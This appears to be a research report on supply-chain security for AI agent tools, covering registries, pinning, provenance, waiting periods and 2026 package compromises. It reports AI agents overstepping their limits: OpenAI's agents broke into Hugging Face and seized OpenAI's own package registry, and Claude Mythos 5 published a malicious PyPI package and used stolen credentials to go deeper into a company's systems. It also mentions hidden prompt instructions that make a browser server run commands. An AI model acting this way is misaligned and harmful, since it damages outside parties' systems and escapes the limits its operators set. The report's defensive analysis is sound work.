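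Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. Its published packages and container images also matched their expected digests, according to noze. This is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't swap the company's software. It would be stronger if noze said where Hugging Face kept the expected digests, because an intruder who could edit them could have made a changed file pass. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that the absence of an unauthorized release doesn't mean the agents lacked write access.

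The evidence about hosted models is weaker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, but didn't explain how the company had checked them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of the company's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27. It says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test. But noze's summary of the timeline doesn't mention any comparison of hosted models with earlier digests.

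It is also unclear whether the agents could have changed those models. They never reached the main database behind Hugging Face's public site, according to Delinea, and Hugging Face's cloud permissions blocked every change they tried. But they stole a key that let them issue valid identity tokens. Hugging Face saw them use these tokens only to read their own private datasets. Delinea's account doesn't establish whether the tokens could also have let them write to someone else's model.

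HiddenLayer's outside investigation, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), examined files that the agents had stored in two public repositories during just under nine hours of the attack. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of 544 files, many of them encrypted, and found evidence of a change to a container image, but couldn't determine the change's purpose. It doesn't identify the image as one of Hugging Face's published images, so the finding doesn't contradict the digest check.

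The repositories also contained working credentials that any visitor could have copied. A complete investigation must therefore consider what other people might have done with them as well as what OpenAI's agents did.

A company that saved a model's file digests before July 9 can compare them with those of the files it downloads now, without waiting for that investigation. A model's publisher can make the same check using its original files. Everyone else has to rely mainly on the word of Hugging Face. It has been unusually open about its mistakes, which is a reason to believe it, but a published list of digests from before the break-in would be better evidence.

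### Names that change hands

An operator can run its identity checks correctly and still give a stranger control of a trusted name. The MCP Registry accepts control of a domain as proof of identity. If Ledgerline lets its domain expire, the next buyer can pass the same check and publish under Ledgerline's name.

OX Security looked for this problem among 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers in five registries. Many shared a host, so there were only 5,095 different hostnames. OX reports in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that about 117 of these (2.3%) no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

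Only six hostnames, about one in 850, had domains for sale, but buying them all would cost at most $72 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old servers, without breaking into a registry or stealing a key. OX sells security services and so has an interest in finding problems, but anyone can check whether a domain is for sale.

A domain's new owner could get a valid certificate, so encrypted connections would look normal. A saved publisher key or a pinned tool definition would offer some protection, because the new owner wouldn't have the key and might not copy the definition exactly. ANS, which also builds names on domains, would need to treat a change of ownership as a new identity. Registries could regularly check for expired domains and suspend the affected names until someone reviews them.

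ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, faces a related problem called scope squatting. A scope is the publisher's part of a skill's name, and a squatter claims one that people associate with somebody else. Suppose Ledgerline has never published on ClawHub and a stranger takes the scope `@ledgerline`. A digest or signature check can confirm that each skill came unchanged from that scope, but not that the scope belongs to the company. A registry could reserve well-known names or require publishers to prove that they control a matching domain. Requiring domain proof is better than first come, first served, provided the registry repeats the check.

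### Central, enterprise and distributed registries

A central registry lets one team settle disputes over names, suspend a malicious release and warn everyone who installed it. But that team's mistakes also reach everyone. If marketplaces copy from the MCP Registry every hour, a false record can spread within an hour, and some copies may remain after the original is removed.

A company can put its own registry between its agents and public registries. The company copies each approved artifact and lets agents load only the copy. On Thursday, the accounts agent would still receive 7c1e from the company's storage, even if the public registry was serving e40b. The MCP Registry doesn't accept servers that can be reached only from a private network, and its maintainers recommend a private registry for those. But they don't support running the official software for this, so a company has to build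 or buy a registry that uses the same interface.

A private registry gives no such protection for a remote tool, which the company can't copy. The company also takes on the risks of being an operator. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, recounts how OpenAI's agents twice took control of OpenAI's internal package registry through previously unknown flaws. An intruder with that much control could replace approved packages for a whole company, so even private copies need digests or signatures that the registry's server can't change.

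Distributed registries are designed to make the choice of operator less important. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, has a directory that identifies each record by a digest of its contents and spreads the records over many servers. If a server returns an altered record, its digest won't match the identifier, so the client can reject it without knowing anything about the server. This is an improvement over a registry that supplies both a file and the digest to compare it with.

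But people ask for "invoice-reader" rather than a 64-character digest, so someone has to tell the accounts agent which digest currently belongs to that name, and whoever does so can give it e40b. Ledgerline could sign a statement that links the name to the digest, but the agent's software would then need to know Ledgerline's key. Digest-based names remove the need to trust whoever stores the record, but the agent must still trust whoever assigns the name.

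Some proposals use a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, to assign names as well. Ledgerline would register "invoice-reader" with its own key, and only that key could change the entry. No single operator could rewrite the entry or easily show one customer a different history. But anyone who stole Ledgerline's key could also change the entry, and there might be nobody with the authority to restore it. If the designers give an administrator that authority, users have to trust the administrator.

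Under ERC-8004, a proposal for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, an agent's entry gives the address of a file that describes it. If that is an ordinary web address, its owner can change the file without changing the blockchain entry. An address that contains the file's digest avoids this. ANS publishes only its log's roots to a blockchain-like ledger. That seems a better fit, since it exposes a dishonest operator and still lets someone withdraw a bad release.

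For agents that handle payments, the best choice at present is probably a private registry that keeps copies of approved artifacts, with their digests stored on a separate system. A company can still use a central registry to find new tools. A distributed directory is more attractive when many organizations need to share records and none will accept another as the operator.

### Tests that would settle the choice

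The best-documented swaps of 2026 reached users through publishers' accounts. The Paperclip clones came from a dishonest publisher, and TrojanPony's attacker used a real developer's stolen token. Smithery and Hugging Face both lost control of important systems, but neither case has produced a confirmed swap. This suggests companies should worry about publishers first. The evidence is skewed toward publisher attacks, though, because outsiders can examine a malicious release, while an operator may be the only one who can discover a change in its own storage.

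A controlled break-in would be more informative than counting incidents. A registry could make a working copy of its service, give testers full control of the copy's server and every key on it, and ask them to replace 100 artifacts that test clients had already approved. The test would measure how many replacements the clients load. Researchers could repeat it with new clients that have no saved digests, and then with a private registry and a digest-based directory.

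They should also measure how quickly each arrangement delivers an urgent fix and withdraws a bad release. A distributed directory that blocked all 100 replacements but took a week to withdraw a malicious tool might be a poor choice for the accounts department. If a central registry with client-side checks blocked nearly as many and could withdraw the tool in minutes, the department would have little reason to give up its advantages.

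A researcher could now test the claim that MCP clients verify bundles, using only a harmless bundle with the wrong hash in its record and a copy of each popular client. Hugging Face could also publish how it checked its hosted models, where it had kept the digests, and which stolen credentials could write to model storage.

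## Whether a valid signature shows that the publisher meant the release

A valid signature on invoice-reader 1.4.3 shows that Ledgerline's key or release workflow signed the file. A company that installs the file usually also assumes that somebody at Ledgerline decided to release it. Supporters of publisher signatures treat the signature as good evidence of that decision, while supporters of review and change records want the decision itself recorded.

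Attackers poisoned packages on npm and PyPI several times in 2026, which tested the assumption that a valid signature shows the publisher meant the release. The official MCP Registry's records point to packages on both services, and one of the poisoned packages belongs to a Microsoft toolkit for building agents. Some attackers bypassed the publisher's build process, so their files lacked its signature. Others took over the process, which then signed their files as usual.

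### A stolen token at durabletask

Microsoft's `durabletask` is a Python package for running long tasks on its Azure cloud, with more than 400,000 downloads a month. On May 19 an attacker uploaded three malicious versions to PyPI within 35 minutes. Importing any of them started a program that stole cloud credentials and tried to spread to other machines. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, found no tags, releases or build runs for these versions in the project's GitHub repository. SafeDep, in *Malicious durabletask on PyPI*, attributes the attack to a stolen upload token, while Kurmi thinks the attacker may have had a maintainer's account.

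The malicious files almost certainly had no provenance, because a valid attestation from Microsoft's repository needs a publishing workflow to run there, and none ran that day. But users couldn't have taken this as a warning, because Microsoft's genuine releases were also uploaded with a token and so presumably had no provenance either. The package's page on PyPI still linked to Microsoft's real repository.

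Kurmi argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the upload. That is right only if Microsoft had also deleted its old token, since PyPI accepts tokens as well as trusted publishing. Requiring trusted publishing would make a stolen token useless. It would also have blocked an earlier attack, in which thieves used an exposed token to publish malicious versions of two other packages, `litellm` and `telnyx`, as PyPI (2026) reported in April.

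An attacker can get around such a rule in two ways. Someone who controls a maintainer's PyPI account could name their own workflow as the trusted one, so that change should need a second owner's consent. Someone who can push to the repository can start the genuine workflow, which at `durabletask` ran whenever anyone pushed a version tag.

On June 5, according to StepSecurity, an attacker reused the contributor account from the May attack to push a malicious commit to a related Microsoft repository, `Azure/durabletask`. The commit added configuration files that steal credentials when a developer opens the project in Claude Code, Cursor or similar tools. It isn't clear whether the account could also push to the Python package's repository. If it could, the attacker might still have published the same malware, with valid provenance, even if trusted publishing had been compulsory.

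### Genuine provenance at TanStack and AsyncAPI

On May 11, a group that researchers call TeamPCP poisoned 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The group used Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals credentials from the machines it reaches and uses them to poison more packages. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the malicious releases carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance because the attackers had hijacked the project's release process. Level 3, the highest level in SLSA's build standard, requires the build service to isolate each run and to keep its signing keys away from the project's own build steps. These protections make provenance very hard to forge, but they didn't stop the hijacked process from producing valid provenance for malicious releases.

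Hartman doesn't identify the commits in TanStack's attestations. A report by Microsoft on the July attack on AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing software interfaces, gives more detail. On July 14 attackers published five malicious versions of four AsyncAPI packages in about 80 minutes. The attack went roughly like this:

1. An attacker proposed a change to the project. A workflow that prepares previews of the documentation ran on the proposal with access to the project's secrets.
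2. About two hours later, the attacker pushed malicious commits under the name of the project's automation account, `asyncapi-bot`.
3. The pushes started the project's normal release workflows, which built the packages and published them to npm through trusted publishing.

Microsoft says in its summary that the bot's credential was stolen from the preview workflow, but acknowledges in its detailed account that the surviving logs don't show how the attacker got it. Someone had demonstrated the weakness in that workflow on April 29, and a fix proposed on May 17 was still awaiting review when the attack happened.

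All five releases had valid provenance, and everything in it was accurate.

| What the attestation identified | What it truthfully recorded | What a user might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| The package's digest | The release workflow produced these bytes | Somebody had checked the bytes |
| The repository and commit | The source code was in AsyncAPI's own repository | A maintainer had written or approved the commit |
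| The workflow | AsyncAPI's usual release workflow ran | A maintainer had decided to make a release |

TanStack's users could make the same mistake. They had sound evidence that the files came from TanStack's release process, but none that TanStack's developers had wanted the release.

The same attack on the invoice reader would get past even a rule that names Ledgerline's repository and workflow, because the real workflow would build and sign the intruder's commit.

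The underlying problem is that these workflows treat permission to push code as a decision to release it. At AsyncAPI, one of them also required the commit message to have a certain form. The attacker met this condition with "fix: test release workflow on next". Anyone who could read the workflow file could have written a message that qualified.

The AsyncAPI packages installed Miasma, a program that gave the attackers remote control of a user's machine. Miasma also contained code to steal credentials, spread through other packages and tamper with AI tools. The attackers had disabled that code in the copy Microsoft examined, so this release wasn't spreading as a worm, but they could have enabled it later.

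### From one trusted release to the next

The TanStack attack shows how attackers can use credentials stolen from one project to publish a trusted release at another. Hartman, drawing on press reports, traces credentials from TanStack to a malicious version of Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension with about 2.2 million installs and the marketplace's "verified publisher" badge. The malicious version was available for only 18 minutes on May 18, but a GitHub employee's editor updated itself in that time, and the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

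The badge correctly identified the account but did not show whether the publisher intended the release. A day later the same group poisoned 323 npm packages through one maintainer's account, and 42 of them displayed forged Sigstore badges on npm's website. Hartman advises users to stop treating any such badge as a sign of safety, which is good advice about badges. Software that verified the signatures itself should have rejected the forgeries, but it would have accepted TanStack's malicious releases because their provenance was genuine.

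### The agent-framework releases in November

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On November 17 somebody published two malicious versions of its main Python package, `agent-framework`, 33 minutes apart. Both ran a credential stealer every time Python started, even in programs that never used the package.

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) lists several signs that the first malicious release, version 1.26.1, came from outside the normal release process. GitHub had no tag for it, and the project's main branch didn't contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a built package and a source archive together, with a matching version of the framework's core package. Version 1.26.1 had no source archive and still depended on version 1.26.0 of the core.

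A direct upload with a stolen credential therefore looks likely, as in the `durabletask` attack, although Read found no link between the two. Microsoft has not confirmed this. It took the project's GitHub repository offline, which Taylor's *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (2026) calls "a necessary precaution". On December 1, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft had given no date for reopening it. Closing the whole repository suggests Microsoft was worried about more than one upload token. The Register has suggested that an intruder had an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organization, but nobody had confirmed this when KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* repeated it on November 22.

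It is also unclear whether the two releases carried provenance. A file built outside Microsoft's workflow couldn't have a valid attestation from that workflow. But the missing tag doesn't prove the files were built outside it, because an intruder with enough access could have run the workflow on a temporary branch and then deleted the branch. PyPI or Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the upload records, which should show whether each file was uploaded with a token or from a workflow.

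The second release appeared after the first was removed. KBY Technologies rightly concludes that deleting a malicious release doesn't stop the attacker from publishing another. A registry that removes a malicious release should also block uploads to the project until its maintainers have replaced their credentials.

### Checks that might have caught the attacks

A rule naming the allowed workflow and branch would have stopped the `durabletask` uploads if PyPI had enforced it, and probably the `agent-framework` ones. It would have helped less at AsyncAPI, where all five releases came from the legitimate workflows. Three apparently came from the `next` branch and a fourth from `alpha`, so a rule that allowed only `master` would have rejected those four, along with the project's real prereleases. But the attacker also pushed the malicious code to `master` and from there published the stable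 version of `@asyncapi/specs`, which many other packages depend on. Whether the rule would have stopped the TanStack attack depends on which branch the attackers used.

Requiring a second person's approval comes closest to testing whether the publisher meant the release. At AsyncAPI, an approver would have seen a release that nobody had discussed and that added a block of deliberately unreadable code to one source file in each package. A maintainer who looked at the changes at all would probably have rejected it.

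The registry should hold each release until a person confirms it from a device that the build system can't reach. An approval step on GitHub would not have helped `durabletask`, because the attacker published without using GitHub. Confirmation at the registry could have stopped all four attacks, and it doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker got in. It would fail against someone who had also taken over the approver's account and device. Many packages have only one maintainer, so nobody else can approve a release, but asking that maintainer to confirm each one would still stop an attacker who had only an upload token.

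An alert to the publisher could have prevented later malicious releases in these attacks, but not the first one in each. AsyncAPI's first three malicious packages appeared at about 07:10, and the first malicious version of `@asyncapi/specs` followed at 08:06. A maintainer who read an alert promptly would have had most of an hour to disable the bot's account.

The `durabletask` case shows how much a fast response matters. Amazon published a warning 28 minutes after the first upload, but the attacker uploaded two more versions, and Microsoft didn't confirm their removal until 105 minutes after the attack began. At 400,000 downloads a month, the package averages about nine downloads a minute, or nearly 1,000 in 105 minutes, compared with about 90 if Microsoft had removed the first version within ten minutes. These are rough upper figures, since some people would have downloaded older versions.

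Faster detection alone isn't enough, because somebody with the power to remove a release has to act on the warning. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* says the company's scanner flagged both November releases within three minutes, yet users could install one or the other for about 45 minutes. Registries could let a few scanners with good records suspend a new release automatically until a person reviews it.

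A pin would have protected existing users in all four attacks, even if it fixed only the version, because the attackers published under new version numbers. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a loose requirement such as `agent-framework>=1.26` let the malicious versions in. AsyncAPI's users needed a full lock file, since many of them got `@asyncapi/specs` through another package. A pin is also the only check here that users could have applied without any action by the publisher or the registry. Waiting periods for new versions are meant to protect users who first install a package or approve an update during an attack, which a pin does not do.

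### What provenance gives investigators

Defenders of provenance reply that it was never meant to record intentions. They value it because it speeds up investigations and narrows the list of people who could have acted.

The AsyncAPI case supports them. Each attestation linked a package to a commit and a workflow run, so Microsoft could establish which account had pushed the code and when, even though the attacker's original proposal had disappeared from GitHub. Investigators of the `agent-framework` attack had to reason from missing tags and files, and the public still had no explanation two weeks later.

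However, the comparison isn't a fair test. AsyncAPI's workflow records were public, while Microsoft closed its repository and may know more than it has published. Investigators at AsyncAPI could also trace the pushes only to an automation account, and GitHub's logs would have shown the same pushes even without an attestation. Provenance was useful because investigators didn't have to work out which commit had produced each file, but it didn't identify the attacker.

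Provenance can also make a stolen token less useful. If every earlier release of a package has an attestation from its release workflow, users' software can refuse a new release that has none. The thief then has to get into the build process as well. The attackers of TanStack and AsyncAPI did this, but it takes more work than copying a token, and at AsyncAPI it left records that investigators could follow.

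### What PyPI and npm changed

PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). Publishers can't overwrite a file on PyPI, but before this rule they could add files to a version of any age, for example to support another operating system. An attacker with stolen publishing access could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Some users' installers would have chosen it over the original, silently replacing the trusted artifact. PyPI knew of no case of this happening.

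The new rule wouldn't have stopped any of the four attacks, because they all used new versions. It would have kept an attacker from adding files to `durabletask` 1.4.0, which was 41 days old at the time of the attack, but not to `agent-framework` 1.26.0, which was five days old. A user who had pinned the digests of the original files would have been safe in both cases.

Hartman reports that after the May attacks, GitHub cancelled about 61,274 npm access tokens that could publish packages without a second login step. Cancelling them deals with the kind of theft seen at `durabletask`, but not with a hijacked workflow, which gets a fresh token for every release.

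Staged publishing would address both problems. An upload stays hidden until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, much like the registry approval described above. In late 2025, before any of these attacks, GitHub announced plans to add it to npm.

For every malicious release, registries should publish how the uploader logged in, whether the release had valid provenance, how long it was available and how many people downloaded it. These records will show whether such changes work, or whether attackers move to hijacked builds when tokens become harder to steal. Registries should group the records by attack as well as by package, because the 323 packages poisoned on May 19 all came through one account, and counting them separately would make that day look like hundreds of independent failures.

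Comparing projects that use staged publishing with projects that don't would be misleading, because careful maintainers will probably adopt it first. A registry could avoid this by making approval compulsory for a random half of its projects some months before the rest. Even then, attacks may be too rare to show clearly whether approval prevents them. Suppose 20,000 projects take part and one in 1,000 suffers an attack each year. The registry would expect about ten attacks a year in the half without compulsory approval. If the other half had five, chance could easily explain the difference.

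A registry could get an answer sooner by running drills. With the maintainers' consent, it could stage a harmless release that nobody at the project had made and count how many approvers reject it. The result would depend partly on how often those maintainers publish, since people who get frequent approval requests are more likely to approve them without reading.

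## Whether pinning can keep up with legitimate change

A pin would have kept the malicious `durabletask` and `agent-framework` releases away from existing users, but it would have blocked the next legitimate release of each package until somebody approved it. Supporters of publisher signatures would rather let signed updates through automatically, because they expect a company that approves every change by hand to fall behind on security fixes or start approving without reading. Supporters of pinning reply that most updates can wait for a review, as long as there are few enough to read. Who is right depends largely on how often agent tools change and on whether malicious releases are usually discovered before a delayed fix does harm.

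### Corelight's pinned server

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that a pinned MCP server in the company's lab kept changing. The configuration on an administrator's computer named one exact release of the server, and nobody edited it, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

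The cause was uvx, a tool that fetches and starts Python packages on demand. The project had a lock file with hashes, but uvx didn't use it. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it again selected versions of roughly 60 dependencies from PyPI. Most launches reused a saved environment, but the computer still held 19 builds of the same release.

Each rebuild could have pulled in a hijacked package, and the servers on this computer connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Npm packages carry the same risk. In September 2025 an attacker poisoned `chalk` and `debug`, two widely used packages. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, both are indirect dependencies of the official MCP TypeScript SDK, so many server authors depend on them without choosing to.

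Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, launching it directly and turning off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and each one's list of installed packages still matched the list from installation day, so pinning does work if it covers everything.

However, on the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched, and some of those packages were important for security. The project's own lock file had presumably fallen behind. A company that copies a publisher's lock file is therefore also affected by the publisher's delays in updating packages. Older packages don't necessarily have known flaws, but someone has to check whether they do.

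Corelight also reviewed the recommended installation of 35 servers and found that 23 would fetch unpinned dependencies. The 23 include servers that fetch them only when someone installs the server or builds an image, which is less dangerous than fetching them at every launch.

### How often servers change

Kraishan's September 2026 census covered the 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the version before. Kraishan counts a change as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% changed silently at least once, and 4.2% (370 servers) moved a remote address to a different host.

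Most of the 40.6% is probably harmless. Even a spelling correction in a description counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had a rewritten description. The moves to another host matter more, because whoever runs the new host receives the agent's requests. Kraishan thinks most of them were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan therefore recommends asking users to consent again whenever the host changes. This wouldn't be much of a burden. The census found 441 such moves in about eleven months, so a company with 20 of these servers might get one or two requests a year.

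Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days, from April 30 to July 28, using 120 saved copies that covered 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers had some change in their registry record, and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of the servers never changed during the study.

The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with only one version, which have had no chance to change. With those servers included, 21% of all servers changed what they advertised, close to the quarter in Bharti's study.

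At Bharti's rates, a company with 20 typical servers would see two or three changed records and fewer than one changed description a month. An agent's owner could easily read that many changes. But neither study covers the tool definitions that the model reads, because the registry doesn't hold them. The description in a registry record is a separate text of at most 100 characters.

Dependencies are the bigger problem. Corelight's server went through three sets of dependencies a week. If each new set needed approval, the owner of 20 such servers would get about 60 requests a week, too many to keep reviewing carefully.

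### Why checking the busiest servers first misses most changes

A registry with few reviewers might recheck the servers that have changed most often. This seems sensible, since the 5% of servers that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes in Bharti's study. Bharti tested the idea by ranking servers by their number of changes in the first part of the study, then counting how many later changes reviewers would have caught by following that ranking.

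Rechecking the top 5% caught only 26% to 29% of the listed servers that later changed, and only 19% to 22% of those that rewrote their descriptions. A few servers change repeatedly, so a reviewer who watches them sees many changes but misses most of the servers that change. For descriptions, the ranking is also arbitrary beyond about the top 5%, because only about that share of servers had ever rewritten one.

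The ranking also can't include servers that don't exist yet. About half of the servers that changed in the later period had joined the registry after the ranking. New servers change most often, with three to five times as many changes per day in their first week as in their tenth. Such a ranking would also help a patient attacker, because it puts servers that have never changed last.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the whole registry at fixed intervals. At July's rates, the first rule would require about 39 checks a day, and a weekly pass would add about 2,700 a day. An automated scanner could manage that. A single company doesn't need a ranking, since its software can hash every tool definition it receives.

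### Waiting before accepting a release

With a waiting period, often called a cooldown, a user's software ignores a new release until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody will find any malicious code in the meantime. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits at least three days by default, except for security fixes.

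The best test of waiting periods is in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious npm versions listed in GitHub's security advisory database.

| Waiting period | Reconstructed releases kept out, of 41 | Listed npm versions with an advisory by then |
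|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

A three-day wait would also have kept out 40 of the 41 releases, because each was removed within 2.5 days. The removal time of the other one is unknown.

The figures in the last column are lower, perhaps because the reconstructed attacks are famous and many people were watching them. But they probably understate the protection, since an advisory often appears after the registry has removed the release. Neither set of figures includes undiscovered malicious releases. In a smaller review by William Woodruff, summarized in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week.

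A malicious package can compromise real systems within about an hour of being uploaded. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the company mistakenly told its Claude Mythos 5 model that it had no internet access. The model found instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, and the model had used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. Anthropic later called this the most concerning misalignment among its incidents.

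Nobody had trusted the package before, so this was not a silent swap. It is still a useful warning, because the package reached 15 systems in an hour. Waiting a day to install it would have protected an ordinary company. The scanner needed better isolation instead, because it has to install new packages to test them.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to discover the attack. If everyone waited, fewer early victims would raise the alarm. That is a fair objection to depending on victims, but scanners don't have to wait. PyPI's systems caught the Claude model's package, and Endor Labs' scanner flagged the `agent-framework` releases within three minutes.

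Waiting is less useful for skills. The cloned Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks after the attacker made them malicious, so a seven-day wait would not have been enough. The malicious code also appeared under existing listings, so a wait counted from the listing date would have ended even sooner. Similarly, version 1.4.2 of the invoice reader came out months ago, so e40b, the digest swapped in on Thursday, would pass any wait that starts at the version's release date. The wait should instead start when the company first sees the new digest.

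A company can't apply a waiting period to a remote tool, because the old version is gone as soon as the operator replaces it. The company can only accept the new version or stop using the tool.

Users should also check how strictly their software applies the rule. Recent versions of pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, wait one day by default but install a newer release if no older one fits. Santos-Grueiro advises setting the period explicitly, which removes that exception.

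### What waiting and strict rules cost

*dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues that a flat waiting period is a bad trade because it prolongs exposure to known flaws whenever a fix comes out, for only a speculative benefit. For packages, though, the benefit looks well established, given how quickly registries removed the malicious releases. The longer exposure is a real problem, but a company can avoid most of it by treating security fixes differently.

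Suppose the invoice reader's dependencies need 12 security fixes a year. If each fix had to wait seven days, the company would be exposed to known flaws for a total of 84 days. Exempting security fixes from the wait and reviewing each within a day would cut that to at most 12 days. A thief could abuse this exemption, as with emergency reviews, so it should apply only when someone other than the publisher has issued an advisory about the flaw.

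A short wait before installing a fix is less risky when the fix comes out before the vulnerability is published. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that this happened for about 83% of vulnerabilities in npm packages. Part of the wait may then pass before most attackers know about the flaw, although a skilled attacker can work it out from the fix.

Projects that adopt a waiting period seem to keep it. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot adopted one in the ten months after GitHub introduced the option, and all 135 still had one at the end. Seven days was the most common choice. A few projects exempted particular packages, such as cryptographic libraries that need fast fixes. The study doesn't establish whether seven days is better than GitHub's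 three days.

A strict rule can also block a repair. Pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin (provenance) than an earlier one had. In 2023 a maintainer of `semver`, a package with about a billion downloads a week, published a security fix for an older version by hand, without provenance. Pnpm's rule treats that fix, version 6.3.1, as a possible takeover. When Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of this fix.

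The users' response is some of the best evidence on how people react to false alarms. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37% of them had added exceptions. Most of the exceptions named an exact version, so the rule still checked everything else. But 290 repositories exempted whole packages, which would also let in a thief's next release. The figures leave out people who got tired of the rule and turned it off, so they probably understate the problem.

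### Servers that no longer get fixes

A company that pins a tool and never reviews it again may end up using one that nobody maintains. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in Anthropic's old reference servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hidden instructions to the agent can make the server run any command on the user's computer. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and don't plan to fix it.

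Coding agents still install deprecated servers, apparently because the models learned the names in training. In one session, an agent looked up a package, got a message that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though the number of users is probably much smaller because one user can download a package many times. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses the worst flaw.

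A pin wouldn't detect any of this, because an abandoned package's digest never changes. Checking the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities wouldn't help either, because these four flaws aren't on it. The company also has to check whether someone still maintains the tool. In Kraishan's census, servers with archived code had about one and a half times the odds of a serious scanner finding, after adjusting for the code's size and age. Only a little over half of the scanner's findings were correct in a manual check, so this is weak evidence that unmaintained tools are more likely to have serious flaws.

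### An update policy for the invoice reader

The accounts department doesn't have to choose between freezing the invoice reader forever and accepting every release. It can freeze everything by default and then handle different changes at different speeds:

1. The company keeps its own copy of invoice-reader 1.4.2 and installs it from a full lock file that includes Scancore's image library. Starting the tool never downloads anything.
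2. Every night, a program compares the lock file with new security advisories and checks whether any publisher has archived or deprecated a package. It reports problems but doesn't install updates.
3. Once a month, the owner reviews all ordinary updates together. The company considers only releases whose digests it first saw at least seven days earlier, and tests them on sample invoices.
4. A security fix with an independent advisory skips the wait, but a second person reads the changes within a day. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the agent stops using the tool until the fix is in place.
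5. A changed tool definition or network address always needs the owner's approval, even in a security fix.
6. If a publisher stops maintaining a package, the company replaces it within three months, or at once if it has a serious flaw.

Under this policy, Thursday's swap fails because the accounts agent loads the company's own copy, 7c1e. If a thief publishes a malicious 1.4.3 from Ledgerline's account, Ledgerline and the scanners have at least a week to notice it before the owner considers the update. If they all miss it, the owner still sees the added sentence about sending invoices elsewhere. Seven days is better than three because the company reviews ordinary updates only once a month, so the longer wait adds little delay.

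The policy also reduces the number of approvals. If the invoice reader's dependencies changed as often as those of Corelight's server, it would go through about 156 sets of them a year. With monthly reviews and 12 security fixes a year, its owner would get 24 approval requests. A company with 20 such tools would still get about nine requests a week, so it should review each shared library once for all the tools that use it.

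If Ledgerline runs the invoice reader remotely, the company can't freeze it or delay its updates. The company can block a changed definition, but then the accounts agent has no invoice reader until the owner responds. That is a good reason to run a local copy of a tool this important.

### Measurements that would improve the policy

The biggest gap is in data on live tool definitions. Researchers could fetch the tool lists of a few hundred randomly chosen servers every day for three months, save the hashes and record which changes came with a new version number. A company could then estimate how many approval requests the fifth rule would produce.

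Nobody seems to have measured how long MCP servers go without security fixes that are already available either. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured this for Maven, the main registry for Java, by counting the days a project remains exposed before adopting a fix. If the fix was released without an announcement, the count starts when the fix was released or the flaw was publicly disclosed, whichever came first. A similar study of MCP servers should separate the publisher's delay from the user's. Corelight's 40 outdated packages suggest that publishers may cause much of the delay, in which case companies should build their own lock files.

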